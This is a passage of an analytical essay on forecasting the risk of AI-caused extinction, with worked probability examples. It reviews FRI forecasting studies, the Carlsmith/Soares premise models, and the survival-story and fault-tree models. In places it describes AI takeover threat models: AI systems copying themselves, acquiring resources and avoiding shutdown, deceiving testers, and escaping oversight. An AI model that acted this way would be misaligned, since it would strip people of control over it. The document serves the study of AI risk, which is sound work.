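| By 2070, spending on AI is very high and alignment looks hard, but politicians pay little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and convincingly aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
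| AI matches graduate students in a broad test by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI systems buy goods and services by themselves on a large scale by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The superforecasters' top score of 6.34% is well below the 24% for Carlsmith's premise 3 on the same measure, partly because premise 3 is a gateway in his model and none of the events in the table is. If AI has not killed a million people by 2050, it could still cause extinction by 2100, so a "no" removes little of the risk. A "yes" would raise the superforecasters' estimates 23-fold on average, but they gave it only about a 6% chance.

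### How far one person moved the ranking

The superforecasters' question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life ranked second because of one person. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Scenarios in which it happened therefore made up half of this person's total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), which made the question worth 25% of the maximum to them. It was worth only about 0.5% to the other seven, who on average would not have changed their estimates.

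McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers in the average because an outlier in a group of eight may represent a real faction among forecasters. That would be more persuasive if the outlier had been consistent. In the quick ratings two months earlier, the same person's answers had made the question worth 1.8%, and its wording had not changed. The person's favourite then was the question about pathogens, at 43%, which later fell to 1.2%. (The researchers had finished writing that question in the meantime, so the change may be partly due to the new wording.)

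The rest of the group was not much more consistent. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between the quick ratings and the careful ones was 0.03. Every superforecaster's quick answers gave the question about deep-learning revenue a value of zero, but it ranked third in the careful round. The correlation for the 2050 and 2070 ratings was 0.99, but most of that could come from a single extreme answer about mass deaths that barely changed between rounds.

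No difference between any two questions was statistically significant in either group. Among the superforecasters' questions for 2050 to 2070, the one about shutting down a power-seeking system was probably the most dependable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the ratings, it scored higher than the others in 87% of comparisons, compared with 67% for the question about mass deaths.

### Comparison with popular forecasting questions

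McCaslin and colleagues also tested whether their interviews produced better questions than the public already had. They took ten popular questions about AI from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can make forecasts, and had the superforecasters rate them in the same way. Among questions due to be settled by about 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily have been chance (p = .10).

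Without the one outlier rating, the 2030 questions from the interviews would still be about six times as informative as the popular ones. Many of the popular questions had little to do with extinction. For example, the superforecasters learned essentially nothing from the questions about whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster or whether AI could generate a full-length film.

A bigger problem is that the comparison favours the interviews. The researchers chose most of the questions from the interviews because they scored well in the quick ratings, but chose the popular questions because they attracted many users. To check the filtering, they also included two questions picked at random from the bottom half of the ratings. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the popular questions, which averaged 0.12%. So interviewing experts may not be enough to produce informative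 questions, and much of the advantage may come from having forecasters rate the questions and discarding the weak ones. Metaculus and Manifold could do that with their existing questions.

The nine-fold figure also comes only from the superforecasters. The experts rated only two of the popular questions. They ranked one near the bottom and the other, about AI matching graduate students by 2040, third of the 13 questions they rated.

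### The same event can move two groups in opposite directions

The experts' top question was whether the world would still lack a highly capable, convincingly aligned AI system in 2070. A "yes" would raise the experts' risk estimate to about 1.5 times its original value but lower the superforecasters' estimate to 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a "yes" to mean that highly capable AI had not arrived. The experts presumably took it to mean that such AI existed and nobody had aligned it.

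Both readings are sensible, because the question combines two premises. It resolves "yes" if capable AI doesn't exist or if it exists but isn't aligned, and these outcomes have opposite implications for the risk. So how someone reacts depends on how likely they already think capable AI is. A modeler could avoid this by asking separately whether capable AI exists and whether it is aligned if it does.

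The experts also found questions about 2050 to 2070 much more informative than questions about 2030 (5.9% of the maximum versus 0.63%, p = .043). The superforecasters showed no clear difference between the two periods. If the experts are right, most of the evidence that would change their minds will come too late to help with decisions this decade.

Some of the questions the experts never saw may be better for 2030. FRI's staff and collaborators stood in for the experts when drawing up the shorter list, and their ratings of the 2030 questions had a strong negative correlation with the experts' ratings. The question about AI systems buying goods, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half, came second in the experts' ratings of the 2030 questions. Neither group carefully rated 62 of the original 75 questions.

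### Four events at once

Ratings of single questions can't show whether two questions provide the same information. To find out, McCaslin and colleagues chose four events that had scored well with the superforecasters: the exclusion of many people from ordinary life, feasible pathogens, mass deaths, and the shutdown of a power-seeking system. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of these events happening or not, and the risk of extinction under each. Their answers implied an overall extinction risk of 0.94%.

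| What happens | Change in the risk of extinction | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four events | 0.3 times | 0.3% |
| Neither feasible pathogens nor mass deaths | About half | About 0.5% |
| Both feasible pathogens and mass deaths | 6.6 times | 6.2% |
| All four events | 10.7 times | 10% |

The superforecasters put the chance of both feasible pathogens and mass deaths at 2.8%, but about 19% of the total extinction risk they forecast falls in that scenario.

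The last two rows suggest that the questions overlap. If pathogens and mass deaths have both occurred, learning that the other two events have also happened multiplies the risk by only 1.6. When the superforecasters rated those two events separately, they said one would multiply the risk by 13 on average and the other by 2.4. If the events provided independent evidence, together they would multiply it by about 32.

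Much of the difference between 32 and 1.6 comes from averaging the forecasts in different ways, though. The earlier figures average each person's multiplier, so the forecaster who would go from 0.1% to 10% contributes a multiplier of 100 and dominates the result. The figures for the combinations average the probabilities first, which gives that person much less influence. The overlap is probably real, because all four events are signs of dangerous AI or of ways it could kill people, but we can't tell from these averages how large it is.

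Overlapping evidence about extinction is also different from correlation between the events. In the earlier survey, the superforecasters gave feasible pathogens a 39% chance and mass deaths about 6%. The product, 2.3%, is close to the 2.8% they later gave to both events happening, so they may have considered the two nearly independent. But the surveys took place months apart and used different methods to combine the answers. McCaslin and colleagues say the exercise let them see whether the answers were correlated, but they report no correlations.

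### Skeptics and worried experts work together

FRI's other study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes how 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks on this in the spring of 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism movement. The study's question was slightly broader than extinction because it included a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years.

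During the project, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Poor understanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

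The participants looked for cruxes, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if several more years of progress produced no such finding.

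Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one group. The concerned participants cared most about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI systems. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes for either group.

These preferences resemble those in the conditional-trees study, but the resemblance is weak confirmation because the studies shared participants. All eight superforecasters who rated the conditional-trees questions had already taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and the researchers chose the conditional-trees experts from the collaboration's list of candidates.

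In each group, another highly informative crux was whether other members of the group would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would assume that their peers had seen important new evidence. Such a crux can improve a forecast but does not identify that evidence. It is also useless as a target for intervention, since persuading the peers would not make AI any safer or more dangerous.

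For at least half of the participants in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant who starts at a 25% chance of catastrophe might give a crux a 20% chance, then move to 6.2% if it happens or 29.7% if it doesn't. In another, a skeptic who starts at 1% might move to 3.37% if the crux happens or 0.41% if it doesn't. If both were considering the same crux, their forecasts would end up less than 3 points apart if it happened and about 29 points apart if it didn't, which both think is more likely.

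### When can a crux narrow a disagreement?

FRI measures this with the value of discrimination, which is how much the answer to a question should reduce the gap between two people's forecasts on average:

Value of discrimination = gap now − [p × gap if true + (1 − p) × gap if false]

Here p is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. To find it, FRI converts both probabilities to odds, multiplies them and takes the square root. FRI calculates the gaps using the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions, but percentage points make a simpler example. Suppose two people disagree about both the crux and the catastrophe:

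| | Worried person | Skeptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux is true | 90% | 10% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Risk if the crux is true | 27% | 5.5% | 21.5 points |
| Risk if the crux is false | 7% | 0.5% | 6.5 points |

Their odds on the crux are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, so the compromise probability is 50%. The expected gap after learning the answer is therefore the average of 21.5 and 6.5 points, or 14 points. The value of discrimination is 10 points, which is 42% of the disagreement.

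The real cruxes had a much smaller effect. The METR question, the best the participants found for bringing the groups together, would narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%. FRI calls a question like this a convergent crux. A divergent crux has a negative value of discrimination, meaning that the two people should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

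The formula implies that if two people agree on the probability of a crux, learning the answer can't be expected to bring their forecasts closer, which helps to explain these small numbers. Suppose both people in the example gave the crux a 50% chance. The worried person might go to 35% if it were true and 15% if it were false, and the skeptic to 1.5% or 0.5%. The gap would become 33.5 or 14.5 points, which still averages 24. Other numbers couldn't make the average gap smaller, because each person's two possible forecasts must average out to their present one. The same limit applies when the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the gap.

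A convergent crux therefore has to be a question on which the two people make different forecasts. Such questions were probably scarce. In FRI's forecasting tournament the year before, AI experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but disagreed about extinction.

Another explanation from FRI is that if a single question could resolve much of a large disagreement, the two people would already disagree less. That doesn't follow, because they could both know about the question and still disagree until someone found out the answer. The people in the table disagree enormously, and one question would resolve 42% of their disagreement.

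Longer-term expectations seem to explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. Powerful AI is close to a gateway assumption for the catastrophe, but it can't be a crux between the two groups because they agreed about it. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

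When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as the population halving, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The two groups may therefore disagree more about when AI will do great harm than about whether it will. But the long time period only partly explains why these medians are close, because this question also covers disasters that humanity would survive.

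### Swapping one answer at a time

Two people who have filled in the same model can also find which premises account for their disagreement without waiting for any event. Each person replaces their answer to one premise with the other's, keeps the rest, and sees how far the forecast moves. Carlsmith and Soares are a good test of this method because their probabilities for the same six premises multiply to about 5% and 69%, respectively.

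| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's forecast with Soares's answer | Soares's forecast with Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 85% | 6.7% | 52.8% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 11.6% | 30.7% |
| 4. A trillion-dollar failure | 65% | 95% | 7.5% | 47.2% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 12.2% | 29.1% |
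| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 5.4% | 65.6% |

Premises 3 and 5 matter most to both Carlsmith's and Soares's forecasts. Soares's forecast is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and these two premises account for a factor of 5.3. Adopting Soares's answer to premise 5 would raise Carlsmith's forecast by 7 percentage points, while adopting Carlsmith's answer would lower Soares's forecast by 40 points. Carlsmith's forecast would change less because his other answers keep the product low.

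Agreeing on a premise can also widen the gap between two people's forecasts. If Soares had been more optimistic than Carlsmith about premise 6 alone, adopting Carlsmith's figure for it would have raised Soares's forecast further above Carlsmith's.

Like other tests that change one answer at a time, this swap doesn't account for correlation. Soares thinks premise 4 would rarely be true without premise 5, so he could hardly accept Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 without changing his other answers. The swap also shows only where two people disagree. They still need something like the METR question to find out what evidence could change their minds.

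### Will people update as they predicted?

All of these results depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there is little evidence that they do. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often gave answers that could not all be true, such as a 10% chance of an event and a 5% risk of extinction if it happened, but only a 0.1% risk overall. (The first two figures already imply at least 0.5%.) The survey flagged these contradictions and prompted people to revise their answers, but consistent answers can still be bad predictions of people's future opinions.

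Between July 2023 and the survey of combinations in early 2024, two superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. These increases were larger than the average increase the group had predicted for any event except mass deaths and the exclusion of many people from ordinary life. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether news about AI caused these changes or whether thinking through the 16 combinations made the forecasters more worried.

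FRI's researchers have proposed testing participants' predictions by asking them for new forecasts once the 2030 answers are known and comparing these with what they had predicted. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues put the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators on Metaculus, along with questions about the risk of extinction conditional on each indicator. This lets a larger group make the same kind of prediction.

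The wording of the questions could weaken the test. The expert who suggested the question about deception imagined a released AI system doing something harmful that an investigation found was no mistake. The final version resolves "yes" if any of three conditions is met, including a leading AI company publicly reporting deceptive behaviour by one of its most advanced systems. A company could meet that condition by publishing a safety test in which its model misled the testers. Forecasters who expected a serious incident might barely react to such a report, even though they had said that a "yes" would triple their estimate.

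Correlation between cruxes makes the test even harder. FRI acknowledges that it did not ask how the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration were related, so it doesn't know how participants would react to several answers at once. If METR finds that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down, other cruxes about AI capabilities will probably come true in the same few years. Suppose a forecaster has said that each of two such events would triple the risk. If both happen and the forecast only quadruples, the forecaster may have reacted too little, or may have correctly judged that the second event gave little evidence beyond the first. We could tell which only if the forecaster had also said in advance what the risk would be if both happened. Baseball would allow a quicker check because games are decided within hours, and FRI has already run a conditional-trees experiment on their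 outcomes.

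## Why are solutions harder to model than failures, and how can both be included?

Most scenario risk models describe failure pathways, the sequences of events that lead to the bad outcome, in much more detail than solution pathways, the sequences that avert it. For example, the conditional-trees interviews asked by default for events that would raise the risk of extinction. A typical solution pathway is a warning followed by an effective response. Omitting such pathways makes a forecast overestimate the risk, although adding them carelessly can lead to an underestimate.

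### Why modelers leave solutions out

An engineer can list many of the ways a reactor might fail by going through its parts, but a solution may depend on a part that nobody has invented yet. Grossi mentions that Bell Laboratories at first turned down a patent application for the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. A forecaster at the time could hardly have listed the problems that lasers would later solve.

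Modelers can add a node for "some other solution", but they have almost no evidence about its probability. In the example that Grossi criticised, four safeguards with a 50% chance of working each left a 6.25% risk of catastrophe. He points out that adding a fifth, unspecified safeguard with a 50% chance would halve the risk to 3.1%. Splitting "some other solution" into four possibilities with a 50% chance each would reduce it to 0.4%. That last step is exaggerated, since someone who gave the whole group 50% has no reason to give every member 50%. But Grossi is right that nothing in the model shows which figure to use.

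People also respond to warnings, and a published forecast is itself a warning. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a dangerous situation that will become a catastrophe unless somebody intervenes. People try harder when the forecast is worse, so the chance that they succeed is always twice the published risk. A forecaster who ignores this and publishes 30% raises the chance of success to 60%, which makes the true risk 12%. Publishing 12% would lower the chance of success to 24% and make the true risk 22.8%. The only forecast f that remains correct after publication satisfies this equation:

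f = 0.30 × (1 − 2f)

The answer is 18.75%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that people's reactions don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. Finding it requires knowing how strongly people will react, and nobody knows that for AI risk.

A probability may also already include the response. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5, for example, allows for the world organizing itself after a disaster. If a modeler added a seventh premise, "the world fails to respond", and multiplied by its probability, the same response would reduce the forecast twice. The modeler can prevent this by asking each expert which responses they have assumed.

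A solution to one danger can also make another worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict between control and distribution. Restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies might prevent misuse, but it could also help them concentrate power. In an invented example, the restriction reduces the risk of a misuse catastrophe from 4% to 2% but raises the risk of a permanent seizure of power from 3% to 6%. If the two can't both happen, the total risk rises from 7% to 8%, though a model that included only misuse would show risk falling by half.

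A solution that fails can still change the risk. Grossi imagines that an accident persuades governments to ban AI research, which then loses its funding. A powerful system eventually appears anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people know less about how to control it than if the research had continued. He thinks something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where research funding fell after the major accidents and safer reactor designs came more slowly. A model therefore needs an arrow from an attempted ban to the success of oversight as well as to the arrival of powerful AI.

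These difficulties limit existing models. Jackson and colleagues observe that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for choosing between safeguards or comparing policies.

### Adding a rescue to the model

Correlation matters for solutions in the same way as it does for failures. Suppose again that the world is equally likely to be hard or easy. In the hard world, a dangerous situation is more likely to arise and people are less likely to deal with it in time.

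| | Hard world | Easy world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous situation arises | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| A rescue succeeds, if one is needed | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Catastrophe | 45% | 4% | 24.5% |

A model without the rescue would give a risk of 30%. A modeler who adds the rescue but treats it as independent of the danger would use the 35% average and get 30% × 65%, or 19.5%. The correct figure is 24.5%, the average of the last row. Leaving out the rescue makes the forecast 5.5 points too high, and treating it as independent makes the forecast 5 points too low, so the two errors are almost the same size.

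The 35% is wrong because people need a rescue mostly in the hard world. Once a dangerous situation has arisen, the probability of the hard world rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance of a successful rescue falls to 18%:

(0.83 × 10%) + (0.17 × 60%) = 18%

Multiplying 30% by the remaining 82% gives the correct 24.5%. If the modeler applied the 18% to a figure that already included the rescue, the forecast would fall to 20%, and the double counting would undo most of the correction. An expert asked "How likely is the world to handle a dangerous AI system?" might reasonably answer 35%, but the model needs the answer to a question that begins "Suppose a dangerous AI system has appeared."

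Adding more rescues of the same kind helps less than their average chance of success suggests. Suppose a second attempt has the same chances as the first, and the two succeed or fail independently within each world. The risk falls from 24.5% to 21%, whereas treating both attempts as independent 35% chances would give 12.7%. If the second attempt instead worked in a different way and had a 35% chance in either world, the risk would fall to 15.9%. Both kinds of second attempt have the same average chance of success, but the different one helps more because it still has a 35% chance in the world where the first is likely to fail.

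Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much correlation matters when several techniques are used to make AI safe. Suppose ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and any one working would be enough for safety. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, or developers being unwilling to accept the "safety tax", the performance or money lost by making a system safe. They tentatively conclude that many of the techniques would fail under the same conditions, though with notable differences. They recommend that researchers often favor a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it fails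 more often. Their comparison is theoretical, so it doesn't supply correlations that a modeler could use.

Improving a rescue also lowers the risk more in the hard world. Adding ten percentage points to its chance of success there would lower the risk by 2.5 points, compared with half a point in the easy world, because people in the easy world seldom need rescuing.

### Does survival need everything to go right?

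Soares argued in 2022 that AI ruin is disjunctive because humanity's survival requires several things to go right. His rough model has three main conditions. First, the world has to be in a state where somebody could use advanced AI to keep everyone safe, which requires enough time and governments that don't get in the way. Second, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, noticing every lethal flaw early enough to fix it. Third, the organisation that builds the first such system has to recognise a real solution and want to use it. Each depends on further conditions. Soares thinks failure is likely at many points and puts the chance of ruin above 90%.

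Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity might instead avoid catastrophe without preparing well. In his story of "success without dignity", developers take fairly basic precautions, such as giving AI systems accurate feedback and testing them for bad behaviour. These precautions are enough for systems of roughly human ability, which then help with alignment research and security. He considers this a real possibility, though one that depends partly on luck, and he still thinks the risk is serious.

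Much of the disagreement is about how solutions combine. Suppose there are three possible sources of safety, each with an independent 40% chance of working. Humanity's chance of survival is 6.4% if it needs all three, 35% if any two are enough, and 78% if one is enough. Soares and Karnofsky could agree on all three 40% estimates and still reach very different forecasts. Soares concedes that his conditions can partly make up for each other, since a good enough technical solution might reduce the need for international coordination. The more they can do so, the further the chance of survival rises above 6.4%.

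Correlation also weakens his argument. The underlying force that he expects to push the future through Carlsmith's later stages could equally push it through a list of successes. If each 40% is really the average of 70% in an easy world and 10% in a hard one, all three conditions hold with a probability of 17% instead of 6.4%. (If Soares already allows for earlier successes when he judges the later conditions, his estimate includes this effect.)

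In 2016, the researcher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming, a tendency he calls "sleepwalk bias". His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would let a revolution happen, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that programmers had mostly fixed by the end of 1999. He suggests that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. He also notes that some of these predictions may have been warnings about what would happen unless people acted.

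These examples can't show how common the bias is, because they are all disasters that didn't happen. Others, such as the 2008 financial crisis, did happen. The millennium bug was also unusually easy to respond to. It had a fixed deadline, programmers knew how to repair it, and each company would suffer if its own computers failed. An AI developer that slows down, however, bears the losses itself while everyone shares the benefit. Sleepwalk bias is therefore a good reason to include a response in the model, but not a basis for choosing that response's probability.

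### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) presents the fullest model that starts from the ways humanity could survive. This is the model with four layers of protection that Grossi criticised. Each layer is a "survival story", and humanity survives if any one of them comes true. The four stories are a halt in the science (a "technical plateau"), a ban on the research (a "cultural plateau"), alignment, and oversight.

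Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, nearly does, or permanently loses the ability to make meaningful choices. They consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes survival harder because a ban has to last that long and a small annual chance that oversight fails adds up. Even a one in 10,000 chance per year would become 26% over 3,000 years.

The table shows the chance that each story succeeds, given that the earlier ones have failed, according to five imaginary people.

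| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their individual answers differ by a factor of nine. The paper describes this ratio as a difference in the chance of survival, but those chances, 34% and 99.99%, differ only about threefold. Someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance should put the risk between 32% and 81%. The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which seems to be an arithmetic error.

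Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5% unless someone is very confident in at least one of the stories. For example, a person who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%. They think this shifts the burden of proof, because skeptics usually criticise stories of destruction without explaining how humanity will survive.

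However, the conclusion depends partly on the number of stories, because each extra story lowers the estimated risk. In a reply to the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes a "multipolar" story, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and some have dangerous goals, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add this as a fifth story. They doubt that it changes the total much, because their oversight story already covers much of it if oversight includes AI systems helping to control other AI systems.

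### When do failure and success trees agree?

Dung concludes from the missing story that any model listing ways to survive will overestimate the risk if it misses some, and any model listing ways to fail will underestimate it if it misses some. He therefore recommends building both and treating the results as an upper and a lower bound.

This follows from the fact that either the catastrophe happens or it doesn't. Let F be the total probability of the failure pathways on one list and S the total probability of the survival pathways on the other, with no overlap within either list. Then:

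F ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ 1 − S

The two bounds differ by 1 − F − S, the probability of everything that neither list contains. The two models match only if that probability is zero, which requires both lists to be complete.

In the rescue example, catastrophe can occur in the hard world (22.5%) or the easy world (2%), and survival can occur because no danger arises (70%) or because a rescue succeeds (5.5%). Suppose the failure model leaves out the easy-world catastrophe and the survival model leaves out the rescues. The failure model then gives a risk of 22.5%, and the survival model gives a risk of 100% − 70% = 30%. The true risk of 24.5% lies between them, and the 7.5-point gap is the sum of the omitted 2% and 5.5%.

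The bounds hold only if the probabilities of the listed pathways are right. An exaggerated failure story can push the "lower" bound above the true risk. Both models must also forecast the same outcome by the same date, so Carlsmith's 5%, for disempowerment by 2070, can't be paired with a figure from *AI Survival Stories*, which covers thousands of years. If the models do forecast the same thing and the lower bound is still above the upper one, at least one model is wrong.

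Dung argues that adding "all other ways to survive" completes a list only in name, because anyone estimating that item has to have particular scenarios in mind and will give too little weight to those they haven't thought of. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their result is an upper bound in principle. They compare it with estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but an unlisted reason would be surprising. That comparison seems too generous to a list of ways to survive AI, because people know from experience why guests miss parties but have no experience of a civilization surviving superhuman AI.

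### Four other designs

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, include solutions inside a fault tree. Their model, ASI-PATH, covers AI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass humans in every respect. A catastrophe requires six conditions:

1. Such self-improvement can produce superintelligence.
2. Somebody builds the initial system.
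3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting dangerously.

Each of the last four conditions is the failure of a possible solution. ASI-PATH also includes five interventions: boards that review risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AI systems to restrain others. The diagram represents these as decision nodes, which stand for choices instead of uncertain events. Barrett and Baum note that an intervention may backfire, for example if enhanced humans build unsafe AI. They give no probabilities, so the model shows where an intervention would act but not how much it would help.

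A decision node suits a government choosing whether to set up a review board, but a forecaster predicting whether governments will set one up needs an ordinary node with a probability. Cappelen and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote. They suggest that the risk given a particular safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than the overall risk, which already includes a guess about which strategy people will choose.

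Froolow also built a simulation in which a solution to alignment can arrive before an AI catastrophe. He objected that Carlsmith's model considers only whether AI reaches catastrophe by a deadline. The three possible events in his simulation are an out-of-control AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, and an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic. Each takes a random amount of time, and whichever happens first decides the outcome. With probabilities from his survey, this change reduced the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. Froolow admits that the design is crude, because it treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the danger completely.

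The simplest version of a race has a formula. If a catastrophe arrives at a constant rate a and a solution at a constant rate b, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is:

P(catastrophe first) = a / (a + b)

Suppose the catastrophe arrives at a rate of 2% a year. If the solution arrives at 10% a year in an easy world and 1% in a hard one, the catastrophe comes first 17% of the time in the easy world and 67% in the hard one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average is 42%. Using the average rate for the solution, 5.5%, would give only 27%. A model that includes when the solution arrives therefore still needs to include the shared cause, which here is whether the world is easy or hard.

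Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include all the good endings in one tree with four probabilities. Transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't conflict at first, p₄ is the probability that it can't correct its goals when circumstances change. There are two routes to doom:

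p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The other three endings are no transformative AI, transformative AI without a takeover, and a takeover that goes well, which the paper calls "cornucopia". The next table shows the result for three of the paper's illustrative sets of probabilities. The names come from the paper, and the numbers are not anyone's estimates.

| | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Doom | No transformative AI | No takeover | Takeover goes well |
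|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 19% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 20% | 0% | 70% | 10% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 15% | 0% | 20% | 65% |

The three risks are similar, but the reasons for survival are different. Someone who believed the second row would want to keep people in charge of decisions, while someone who believed the third would rely on the AI having good goals. A model that reported only the chance of doom would hide this difference. The endings must add up to 100% because every fork has a good branch and a bad branch, but Dung's warning about unimagined scenarios still applies to the probabilities. The tree also has no fork for a warning or a response to one. Growiec and Prettner expect investment in safety to affect the chance of alignment, so p₃ already includes any such response.

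The Map of AI Futures, an interactive website, applies a similar idea to a larger flowchart. Users set the probability of each branch, and the site calculates the chance of each ending. They can easily see how much a forecast depends on a solution, as long as they remember that each probability is conditional on the branches before it.

A modeler can combine the strengths of these designs, since none is best for every purpose. The rescue should have its own nodes, with arrows from the dangerous situation and from any shared cause. It usually needs at least three nodes, for whether a warning comes in time, whether anyone acts on it, and whether the action works. In the hard world of the rescue example, these might have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to the 10% chance of success. Experts should estimate the probabilities of good events as well as bad ones, and say which responses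 their other estimates assume. The modeler can then run the model once with the response treated as a forecast and once with it treated as a choice.

### Do warnings produce responses?

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible routes to a ban on dangerous research. Larger accidents are more likely to change policy but less likely to happen. Suppose the worst accident before powerful AI arrives has a 60% chance of being small, a 20% chance of being serious and a 2% chance of being enormous, and that these would lead to a ban 2%, 20% and 80% of the time. The chance of a ban through an accident is then 6.8%, and more than half comes from serious accidents.

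This means that preventing an early accident can raise the risk of a later disaster. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Suppose, for example, that the later risk is 20% without an early accident and 10% with one. Lowering the chance of the accident from 50% to 10% would raise the later risk from 15% to 19%. The technology would also save the city and might make later systems safer, so the example doesn't justify letting accidents happen. Cappelen and colleagues say they want people to make use of accidents that occur, not to cause them.

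History has examples on both sides. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of passenger airships, and nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and car accidents more than a million, and neither has led to a general ban. Cappelen and colleagues add that none of the successful responses has yet lasted close to a thousand years.

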